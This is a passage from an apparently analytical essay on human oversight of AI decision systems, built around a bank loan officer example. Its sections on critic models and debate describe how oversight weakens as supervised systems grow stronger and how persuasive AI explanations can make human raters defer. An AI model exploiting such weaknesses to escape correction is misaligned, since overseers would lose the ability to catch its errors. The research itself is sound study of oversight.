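Another proposal is to make people form their own view before they see the machine's. This didn't improve accuracy in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders, the person first or the machine first, with a more elaborate system. They built a version of GPT-4 that gave its own diagnosis, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticised each suggestion.

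In the trial, 70 clinicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent before seeing it and 82 per cent afterwards. The gap between 85 and 82 could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points. Neither group did better than the AI alone, which averaged 87 per cent.

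The usual argument for having people give their opinion first is that they might otherwise anchor on the AI's. Everett and colleagues found that the AI can also anchor on a person's opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the clinician's suggestions in 3 per cent of cases when the AI went first, and in 48 per cent when it had already been given those suggestions. The clinician's view sometimes influenced the AI even though the researchers had instructed it to disregard that view.

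If a bank officer types "looks fine to me" before asking an AI system for a second opinion, the system's agreement is poor evidence that she is right. The bank could avoid this by having the officer and the system record their conclusions separately, and then comparing them.

Everett and colleagues also describe a participant who noticed that the AI's output listed a fever although the patient's temperature was below the threshold. Its reply immediately acknowledged the error. Lawmakers hope for this kind of checking, which was possible here because the case gave the temperature. However, 8 per cent of the second-opinion cases scored worse on the final diagnosis and next steps after the clinician had seen the AI's answer, while nearly all participants reported that its recommendations had made them more confident. Because the trial didn't plant errors, it is a better measure of the system's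 usefulness than of how well clinicians supervised it.

### What overseers want from the job

All of these remedies depend on an operator who is willing to use them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops with 12 people who had marked student work in psychology or computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what they needed and drew the screens they would have liked.

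Most of the markers started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless, bored or tired. Later they thought it would be better to concentrate on certain answers, such as unusual ones, those with full or zero marks, and those from students close to failing.

The participants wanted to know their role, how the AI worked and where it was weak. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful and to have contact with colleagues. One group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing the strangest answers. Sharing odd files could help officers notice recurring errors, such as redundancy payments appearing as wages.

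Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests because the buttons encouraged people to mark everything again. Removing a bank officer's approval in the same way would move her from in the loop to on the loop, which would go against Spain's guidance for high-risk systems.

Faas and colleagues combined these findings with a theory of what makes work satisfying and drew up twelve points for designers to consider. One is variety of skills, and for marking they suggest mixing exercises, answer lengths and kinds of student mistake. A loan officer might alternate between reading files, looking into odd patterns and talking to applicants.

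Motivation also affected which errors people looked for. One participant searched for marks the AI had wrongly awarded and felt bad about taking them away from students. Another looked for students who would fail because of an AI mistake, and enjoyed the work more. A loan officer might likewise prefer looking for applicants the AI had wrongly refused, and her employer would then learn less about those it had wrongly approved.

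The workshops are good evidence of what some overseers want, but the participants were all aged 20 to 32, and nobody tested whether their designs would help people catch more errors. Some of the features they wanted may weaken oversight. Participants wanted to talk to the AI as a colleague, and one group made it look like a penguin that danced when a student answered well. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may make users more biased.

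### What training has changed

The evidence that AI literacy courses improve oversight is thin. All the doctors in the nudge trial had at least ten hours of instruction in using language models, including practice in evaluating their output. The nudge, a coloured light and an accuracy figure, still improved their scores, so the training had left room for improvement. But neither this trial nor the earlier *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had an untrained group, so the courses may have helped to some extent.

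Medical schools are still trying out such courses. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then practised diagnosis using a web application with a chatbot. The paper describes the evidence on automation bias at this stage of medical training as limited.

Attitudes seem easier to change than judgement. In Everett and colleagues' trial, an hour with the AI system raised the share of clinicians open to using AI for complex reasoning from 91 to 99 per cent. The clinicians had volunteered for a study of AI, so they were probably keen already. Being open to a tool also doesn't make anyone better at noticing its mistakes.

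A general course teaches the loan officer that AI systems make errors, but not that this one confuses one-off payments with wages. The bank could instead give her 50 old files, including some where the system made this mistake, and tell her after each one whether her decision was right. Berger and colleagues found that most experiments didn't give participants such feedback, and their evidence that it helps is still tentative.

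### How a machine critic could help

AI safety researchers study a similar problem called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people could not check unaided. In one method, an AI system produces a critique of another's output. In another, called debate, two AI systems produce arguments for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Much of this work is meant for training models with more knowledge than their supervisors, but the same methods could help a loan officer supervise an AI system.

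For the redundancy payment, a critique might work as follows:

1. The lending system recommends approval and gives the applicant's income as €5,000 a month.
2. The bank's software passes the recommendation and the bank statement to a second model, with an instruction to find the most serious mistake and point to the evidence.
3. The second model, the critic, claims that the €9,000 payment is redundancy money and so the income figure is too high.
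4. The lending system gets a chance to reply. It claims that the payment is an annual bonus.
5. The officer opens the statement at that line. The payment's reference is "severance", so the critic is right.
6. She corrects the label and the system recalculates. His past wage was €2,000 a month, and he may now have no wage at all.

The officer now has to judge only one claim about one line instead of searching the whole file, and she can do this without knowing how either model works.

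A critic could also make the officers' review more likely to do more good than harm. In the earlier example of 10,000 loan decisions, officers who caught 40 per cent of the errors and overturned 3 per cent of the right decisions increased the number of errors from 500 to 585. Suppose a critic flags 80 per cent of the errors and 5 per cent of the right decisions. The officers now read only 875 files, of which 400 contain errors. If they still catch 40 per cent of the errors they read and overturn 3 per cent of the right decisions, they correct 160 errors and add about 14, which leaves 354. But this assumes that a flag doesn't make them more likely to overturn a right decision. If they overturned 30 per cent of the right decisions the critic flagged, they would add about 142 errors and lose most of the benefit.

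### What the debate experiments found

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Each judge gave an initial answer. Then two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent.

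A wrong explanation can be persuasive. In 140 of the single-adviser sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge was still right at the end in only 49.3 per cent of these sessions.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser did not improve it. When groups of judges combined their answers by weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. These gains are large, but each question had only two possible answers, so a single judge after a debate was only about eight points more accurate than guessing.

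*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. It studied people who could see the system's answer and knew that it was usually right, which is closer to the loan officer's position. In one study, 192 participants discussed hard questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75 per cent of the time. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand helped when the model was wrong, but brought no overall advantage. In another study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

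Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from earlier, more hopeful work. They found that participants had probably done well partly because they had information the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. The officer has a similar advantage if she knows the local employers, but she may lose it if the system gets that information too.

### Who checks the checker

Critiques from AI models have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, but the models also invent problems, according to earlier work reviewed in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Larger models are better critics, but their own outputs are harder to criticise. The paper also cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate, in which oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger.

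People may defer to the critic just as they deferred to the system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a persuasive explanation from an AI assistant could lead a human rater to always defer to it, which could cancel the benefit of human rating. In a very small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper on the basis of the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, but the narrower spread is what one would expect if all four people had anchored on the critique.

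The officer needs a critic because she can't check the system herself. If she can't check the critic either, she seems to need a second critic to check the first, and so on. Extra critics help if their mistakes are independent. Two critics that each miss 20 per cent of the errors would then together miss 4 per cent. If they miss the same errors, because they learned from the same data or are copies of the same model, they would still miss 20 per cent.

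Letting a cheaper AI model make the final judgement isn't a reliable solution. In one of Carro and colleagues' set-ups, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance.

The regress can stop where a person can check a claim herself, such as the reference on the €9,000 payment. An institution can also test the critic on files where it already knows the answer, but it will learn only about the kinds of error those files contain. The officer cannot check the risk score herself. Two models could debate at length whether an applicant's chance of default is 40 or 70 per cent, and no line in the file would settle it.

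## Whether operators can weigh trade-offs

Suppose the loan officer knew for certain that an applicant's chance of default was 40 per cent. She still wouldn't know whether to lend to him. That depends on how bad a default is compared with turning away someone who would have repaid, and she can't find the answer by checking the system's work.

### Where to draw the line

A lender turns risk scores into decisions by setting a threshold, a level of risk above which it refuses. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. Of these, 500 have a 5 per cent chance of default, 300 have a 20 per cent chance and 200 have a 50 per cent chance. The scores are exactly right, so there are no mistakes for anyone to catch. The results still depend on where the bank draws the line:

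| Whom the bank refuses | Defaults | Good payers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 185 | 0 |
| Applicants with a 50% risk | 85 | 100 |
| Applicants with a 20% or 50% risk | 25 | 340 |

If the bank starts refusing the applicants with a 20 per cent risk, it prevents another 60 defaults but turns away another 240 people who would have repaid, or four for every default prevented. This is worthwhile only if a default is more than four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. More generally, if a default is r times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the bank should refuse an applicant when the chance of default is above 1/(1 + r).

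A bank that loses €8,000 on a default and forgoes €2,000 of profit on a wrongful refusal has a ratio of 4, which gives a threshold of 20 per cent. If it also counted the applicant's own loss from being refused, say another €2,000, the ratio would fall to 2 and the threshold would rise to 33 per cent. Counting the harm that a default does to the borrower would lower the threshold again. The threshold therefore depends on a non-technical decision about whose losses count.

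Estimates of these costs can differ widely. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates for tools that predict reoffending, which put the cost of missing a reoffender at between 2.6 and more than 15 times the cost of wrongly labelling someone high-risk. By the formula above, those ratios give thresholds of about 28 and 6 per cent. Two courts using these different thresholds could agree that a defendant has a 15 per cent chance of reoffending and still disagree about whether he is high-risk.

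The provider may supply a default threshold, which the bank's credit managers may adjust. The loan officer has no part in setting it, and her screen may show only the word "refuse". The system refuses an applicant with a 25 per cent risk if the threshold is 20 per cent and approves him if it is 33 per cent. Either result looks to the officer like a finding about the applicant, but it depends partly on how many good payers the bank is willing to turn away.

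A better screen would show his risk and the bank's threshold side by side, so that she could see it was a close call. She still wouldn't know whether 20 per cent was the right threshold. If she approves him because she finds a 25 per cent risk acceptable, she is treating a default as less than three times as bad as a wrongful refusal. She may never have considered that comparison, and another officer may disagree with it.

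### A conflict between two kinds of fairness

Choosing a threshold gets harder when groups of applicants have different default rates. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 40 per cent of Group A and 20 per cent of Group B would default. The system flags applicants whose estimated risk is above the threshold. It seems to treat the groups equally, because in both it flags 80 per cent of the people who would default, and 80 per cent of the people it flags would default.

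| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 400 | 200 |
| Would repay | 600 | 800 |
| Flagged, would default | 320 | 160 |
| Flagged, would repay | 80 | 40 |
| Share of good payers wrongly flagged | 13.3% | 5% |

A good payer in Group A is therefore more than two and a half times as likely to get a wrongful refusal as a good payer in Group B. Nobody programmed the system to do this. It follows from a formula in Chouldechova's paper:

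FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of good payers whom the system flags, and p is the group's default rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who would default. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the system misses. The formula gives a false positive rate of 0.4/0.6 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or 13.3 per cent, for Group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8, or 5 per cent, for Group B.

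The formula follows from counting the people in a group. Multiplying the number of defaulters by 1 − FNR gives the number of defaulters flagged. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of good payers flagged, and dividing by the total number of good payers gives FPR. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their FPR must also differ, unless the system flags no good payers or no defaulters.

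The bank could equalise the rates of wrongful refusal, but only by giving up something else. It could remove the flags from 250 randomly chosen applicants among the 400 flagged in Group A. This would lower the group's rate to 5 per cent, but 200 of the 250 would default, and the system would catch only 30 per cent of Group A's defaulters. Alternatively, the bank could flag about 67 more good payers in Group B, which would raise that group's rate to 13.3 per cent and help nobody.

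Chouldechova was trying to explain a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups reoffended at such different rates. In the data, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of white defendants.

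Critics also said that ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high-risk" too low, at a score of 4 out of 10, and that 7 would be more suitable. Chouldechova found a significant gap at both cutoffs. Changing the cutoff affects how many people in each group the tool labels high-risk, but it cannot remove the conflict.

The default rates may have unfair causes. If lenders have charged Group A higher interest, more of its members will have defaulted. The formula still holds, but the bank would have good reason to look at its interest rates as well as its scoring system.

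### Why the officer can neither see nor repair it

A flagged applicant has a four in five chance of default, whether they are from Group A or Group B. The system has read the bank statements correctly and treated equal risks equally, so the officer who opens a flagged file from either group has nothing in it to object to.

The gap appears only in the totals. If she handles 100 files in a week, half from each group, about four good payers in Group A and two in Group B will be wrongly flagged. She can't tell which ones they are, and she won't find out later. To calculate the two rates, she would need to know how many people in each group would have repaid, including those the bank refused.

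Knowing about the gap would not let her close it either. If she approves a flagged applicant from Group A to narrow it, he will probably default. Bringing Group A's rate down to 5 per cent would take 250 such approvals, spread across all the officers. Meanwhile, the officers would have to keep refusing people in Group B with the same risk, who could fairly complain.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to analyse how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. Psychologists use this theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well an operator can tell a bad output from a good one, from response bias, which is how ready she is to object when she is unsure. A simple count of objections would mix up the two, because an operator who objects to everything will catch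 every unfair output even if she cannot tell unfair outputs from fair ones.

The distinction helps explain why unfairness can be harder to detect than inaccuracy. A line in the bank statement contradicts the misread redundancy payment, so an officer can learn to recognise such mistakes. The evidence that a refusal is unfair may lie in hundreds of other files. Telling the officer to be more vigilant would then change her response bias but not her sensitivity, so she would object more often but no more accurately. Gaube and colleagues, citing Langer, Baum and Schlicker, assign the monitoring of group fairness to longer-term oversight.

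People can also disagree about what they are looking for. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the hiring tool's 80 per cent rule, which its provider chose, would bind the person overseeing the tool for the employer. They point out that oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. That suggests she might have to question a result that meets the provider's standard, although the Act gives her no other standard.

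### Tools that make unfairness visible

With the help of a tool, the officer can detect some kinds of unfairness in a single case. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a tool that compares each person with an artificial counterpart. In its example, a reviewer sees that the system has ranked a woman far below her counterpart, which suggests that it has treated her unfairly. The tool also shows the reviewer a man ranked far above his counterpart. If the reviewer sees too many cases like these, she should make sure nobody uses the system until someone has found the cause.

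At the bank, the tool could let the officer see the effect of changing only the postcode, a test that otherwise needs an analyst. But it would not reveal a problem with the treatment of Groups A and B. Applicants with the same finances would pass the tool's comparison if the system gave them the same score, but the gap in wrongful refusals between the groups would remain.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct warning in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole under three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Participants' decisions showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias with the chart than when they worked alone.

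However, recommendations with the chart were only marginally better than those without it, which the researchers had deliberately balanced. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the balanced advice. The researchers also generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment tested how people respond to a warning about bias, not whether a real warning would be accurate. They gave the groups equal reoffending rates to separate participants' bias from bias in the data, which was sensible for their purpose but removed the conflict that Chouldechova describes.

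### How a risk score can change the balance

The officer's own view of the trade-off has so far stayed the same whatever the system shows her, but an experiment in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) suggests that it might change. Green and Chen recruited 2,140 Americans online and assigned about half to decide on government loans for home improvements and the rest to decide whether to keep defendants in jail before trial. Both decisions involve more than risk. The loans are meant to help people on low incomes who can't borrow affordably from a bank, and a defendant awaiting trial has an interest in staying free.

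In each setting, some participants saw a risk score and others did not. The score was a percentage with no recommendation. Green and Chen wanted to know whether the score changed only people's estimates of risk or also how much weight they gave to risk. They couldn't ask participants for an estimate before each decision, because the question would have made them think about risk. So they asked a quarter of the participants to estimate risks and the rest to make decisions, and used the average estimates to work out what the decision-makers probably believed.

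In the loan setting, the score made people's estimates more accurate and lowered the average estimated chance of default from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent. The rejection rate hardly changed, going from 22.1 to 23.1 per cent, even though lower estimates would be expected to lead to more approvals. At the same estimated risk, the score roughly doubled the odds of a rejection. For an applicant with an estimated 30 per cent risk, the chance of rejection was 8.7 per cent among participants who saw no score and 18.8 per cent among those who did.

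Green and Chen then simulated what would have happened if the score had changed only people's estimates of risk. Loan rejections would have fallen from 22.2 to 14.9 per cent. Because the score also changed how people weighed risk, rejections instead rose to 23.2 per cent. Nobody had chosen this second change, which raised the rejection rate by 8.3 percentage points.

In the jail setting, participants who saw the score became more sensitive to differences in risk. They were less likely to detain defendants they considered low-risk and more likely to detain those they considered high-risk. Fewer people went to jail overall, but the simulated gap between Black and white defendants' detention rates grew from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

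Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't. This is a problem for laws that rely on operators to be aware of their own biases, since an officer could sincerely report that the score had not affected her priorities even if it had.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and professionals may behave differently. Green and Chen note that financial professionals have shown similar biases in other experiments, sometimes more strongly than laypeople. They also cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. A risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

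Participants in the loan experiment may instead have rejected whoever looked worst compared with the rest, since they rejected between a fifth and a quarter of applicants whether or not they saw a score. In that case, the score may not have made them more afraid of risk, but applicants would have been no better off, because lower estimates of risk would still not have led to more loans. The experiment shows that installing a score could change a lender's policy without anyone deciding to change it, but it can't show which balance was right.

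In real courts, a judge's decision can also influence how she uses a risk score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that judges in pretrial hearings, who faced high caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny, cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. When a judge mentions a score only if it supports detention, it makes a trade-off she has made on other grounds look objective.

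### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals on a trade-off between fairness and performance. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. They also played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back.

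The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" system took gender and nationality into account, and it favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" system ignored both, which lowered accuracy in the lending task from 92 to 85 per cent. The designers also had to decide what counted as a good applicant, and chose those with scores in the top 30 per cent.

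Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. A third of them had no AI, a third had the fair system and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

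They followed the generic system's advice as readily as the fair system's, despite the warning. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system. With the generic system, it turned into discrimination against women, and there was also discrimination against Italians. The fair system did not remove bias based on nationality, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer people of their own nationality.

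The professionals often went against the system's advice, though they followed it often enough to discriminate. Even when the system graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

Their own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who feared AI would help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. But it also means that putting a human in charge added that person's biases to whatever the system contributed.

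The evidence on company norms comes from follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals. They saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. In the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) conclude that overseers often go along with an AI system's bias when it fits the organisation's norms and objectives.

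That is plausible, but 13 volunteers can't show how common it is, and the experiment did not vary what employers wanted. A bank could test it by telling some officers that it wants to reduce defaults and others that it wants to reach new customers, then comparing which recommendations each group overrides. If the interviews are representative, most officers would treat the bank's threshold as an instruction, and lawmakers could not rely on them to resist an unfair one.

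### The case for discretion

Defenders of human control can accept all this and still want the officer to have some freedom. She may know something the system never recorded, such as that an applicant's only missed payments date from a month he spent in hospital, or that he has a signed contract for a job that starts on Monday. The score could be correct for people with his recorded history and still be a poor guide to him. A case study by HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, calls human judgement indispensable in credit lending, particularly in ambiguous cases.

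Information like this can ease the conflict between the groups. Suppose officers talk to everyone the system flags. They recognise and approve half of the good payers, but they also approve one in sixteen of the people who would default. Wrongful refusals fall from 80 to 40 in Group A, or from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent of good payers, and from 40 to 20 in Group B, or from 5 to 2.5 per cent. The gap between the two rates halves, although good payers in Group A are still more than two and a half times as likely to be refused as those in Group B.

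The officers have prevented 60 wrongful refusals and caused 30 more defaults. This is an improvement under the break-even formula for human review, which counts all errors as equally harmful, but a loss for a bank that considers a default four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. So even when officers use their discretion well, somebody has to decide how harmful each kind of error is relative to the other.

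Green describes a long-standing dilemma for officials such as judges and social workers, who are supposed to treat everyone equally by following rules but also respond to each person's circumstances. Rules make decisions predictable, while discretion lets officials deal with situations that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee. He cites the view that there is no objective answer to how much of each is appropriate.

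If there is no correct answer to how many defaults a public lender should accept to help poorer families, a more accurate system can't find one. This supports giving such trade-offs to people, even if they will settle them imperfectly. The public can then have a person or body that gives its reasons, hears objections and can lose its position over the result. This is also why some people want elected councils to approve such systems. But the argument supports accountable managers and councils more than the loan officer, whom no applicant chose and whose reasons may never be disclosed.

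### Inconsistent officers

Discretion also means an applicant's result can depend on which officer opens his file. Suppose half the bank's officers refuse anyone with a risk above 30 per cent and the other half refuse only those above 50 per cent. An applicant with a 40 per cent risk gets a loan only if his file goes to an officer in the second group. The bank's figures might look reasonable on average, but he would still have reason to feel cheated. The national preferences in the Joint Research Centre's experiment are a worse version of the same problem, because the result depended partly on whether the applicant and the professional came from the same country.

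A single threshold removes this element of chance, but any mistake in it affects everyone. For example, it would refuse every applicant who had missed payments while in hospital. The reasonable response is to separate choices that affect everyone from facts about one person.

The threshold, the weight given to each kind of error, the measure of fairness and the use of postcodes all affect many people at once. Only someone who sees the totals can judge their consequences, so these are policy choices for the bank, within whatever limits the law sets. The officer is in a much better position than the credit managers to judge whether a particular applicant's missed payments came from a hospital stay.

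A useful test of a loan officer's override is whether her reason would apply to many other applicants. If she approves someone because she thinks the bank is too strict, she has changed its policy for one person. But if she has seen the applicant's new employment contract, she can correct the estimate of his risk without changing the approval threshold.

The line between making exceptions and changing policy isn't always clear. As Green and Chen observe, the way frontline officials weigh competing values effectively determines how a policy works in practice, so many individual exceptions can amount to a new policy. Recording the reason for each override would help. If officers keep approving seasonal workers whom the system refuses, the bank can check how many of them repaid their loans, then either change the rule for all seasonal workers or tell officers to stop making the exception.

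## Whether understanding lasts as agents do more of the work

A loan officer can tell a good reason for an exception from a bad one partly because she has judged thousands of loans herself. Once the bank's system reads the statements and recommends decisions, she gets less of that practice, and officers who join after her may get none. AI agents add to the problem by giving her more to check in less time.

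### From doing to checking

Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, describes it as a cycle. An organisation gives a task to an AI system and has the person who used to do it check the output instead. Checking takes expertise, but the checker no longer does the work that builds it. In the essay's example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may eventually stop noticing when an important clause is missing, because she no longer writes contracts herself.

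At the bank, an officer who used to add up wages from statements would at first compare the system's income figure with her own. After a year or two, she might only check that it looks plausible. A colleague hired after the system arrived may never have learned to spot a redundancy payment on a statement.

A gradual loss of this kind can turn useful review into harmful review. In the earlier example of a system that gets 1,000 of 10,000 decisions wrong, officers removed 400 errors and added 270. If the share of errors they catch falls from 40 to 25 per cent, they remove 250 and still add 270. The bank would then make fewer mistakes without them, even though their working day would look much the same as before.

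The essay claims that many overseers could no longer do their jobs without AI, but it gives no measurements. The best measurements come from medicine.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look through the bowel for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and a common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

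The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the software arrived. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

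On days with AI, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. That was about three points higher than on days without AI but about three points lower than before AI was introduced, although the second difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in earlier trials may likewise have come from doctors doing worse without AI.

However, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 at the same time. Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind,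 hardly changed, though these were too rare for a firm conclusion.

Three months is also a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues think doctors may have become less motivated and focused when working without AI. If so, the doctors lost a habit of attention, which they might recover faster than lost knowledge.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to this idea. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

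| | Before AI | AI period, AI on | AI period, AI off | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors were not significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors, when tested without AI, were still using it on other days, and suggest that any deskilling may wear off once AI is removed. That would only partly reassure the bank, because its officer will keep using the system.

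The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. These doctors gained nothing measurable from using the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced doctors had been in the study for about two years on average by the last phase, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

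Sánchez's review looked for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found it only in the Polish study. Both colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors work without the AI. They did not measure how well doctors catch its mistakes, which is the skill an overseer needs. In both studies, doctors using the AI still steered the camera and looked at the whole bowel. A loan officer whose system reads the statements for her loses more practice than these doctors did, so the effect on her could be larger.

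### People who are still learning

Experienced doctors had already developed their skills before they used AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that people who learn a job with AI may never develop the skills they would need to take over from it.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking AI for help, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The paper links weaker learning to help that replaces a person's own reasoning, so how people use AI matters as well as how often. But participants chose whether to ask, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their learning. The experiment covers only short-term learning, so it doesn't show how long the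 difference would last.

Programming offers evidence over a much longer period. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Nothing on the site prevents people from using AI. Yao linked the users to the entry lists of two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. He distinguishes programmers who let AI replace their practice from those who use it to practise better. The two groups can produce the same work with AI while differing in what they have learned. His findings are consistent with programmers who use AI to practise better qualifying for the competitions, and those who let it replace their practice failing to qualify. The study was not an experiment, though, and ambitious programmers may both practise more and use AI differently.

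A bank faces the same difficulty with two new officers whose decisions look equally good. One reads each statement and uses the system to check her own judgment, while the other copies the system's answer. The bank can tell them apart only by giving them files to decide without the system.

Few organisations collect this kind of evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that controlled studies can measure learning but only on a small scale, while companies' usage data cover millions of people but show only what those people do with AI, not what they learn. The paper explicitly does not claim that AI is already eroding learning at scale.

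### What an operator of agents has to follow

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring system with an agent that handles a whole application. The agent writes a plan, asks the applicant for missing documents, requests his credit record, works out his income, estimates the risk, drafts a letter and sends it. Several of these steps involve tool calls, in which the agent gets another program to do something, such as search a database or send an email. Later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. If the agent counts the redundancy payment as salary when it works out his income, the risk estimate, the decision and the letter will be consistent with one another but wrong.

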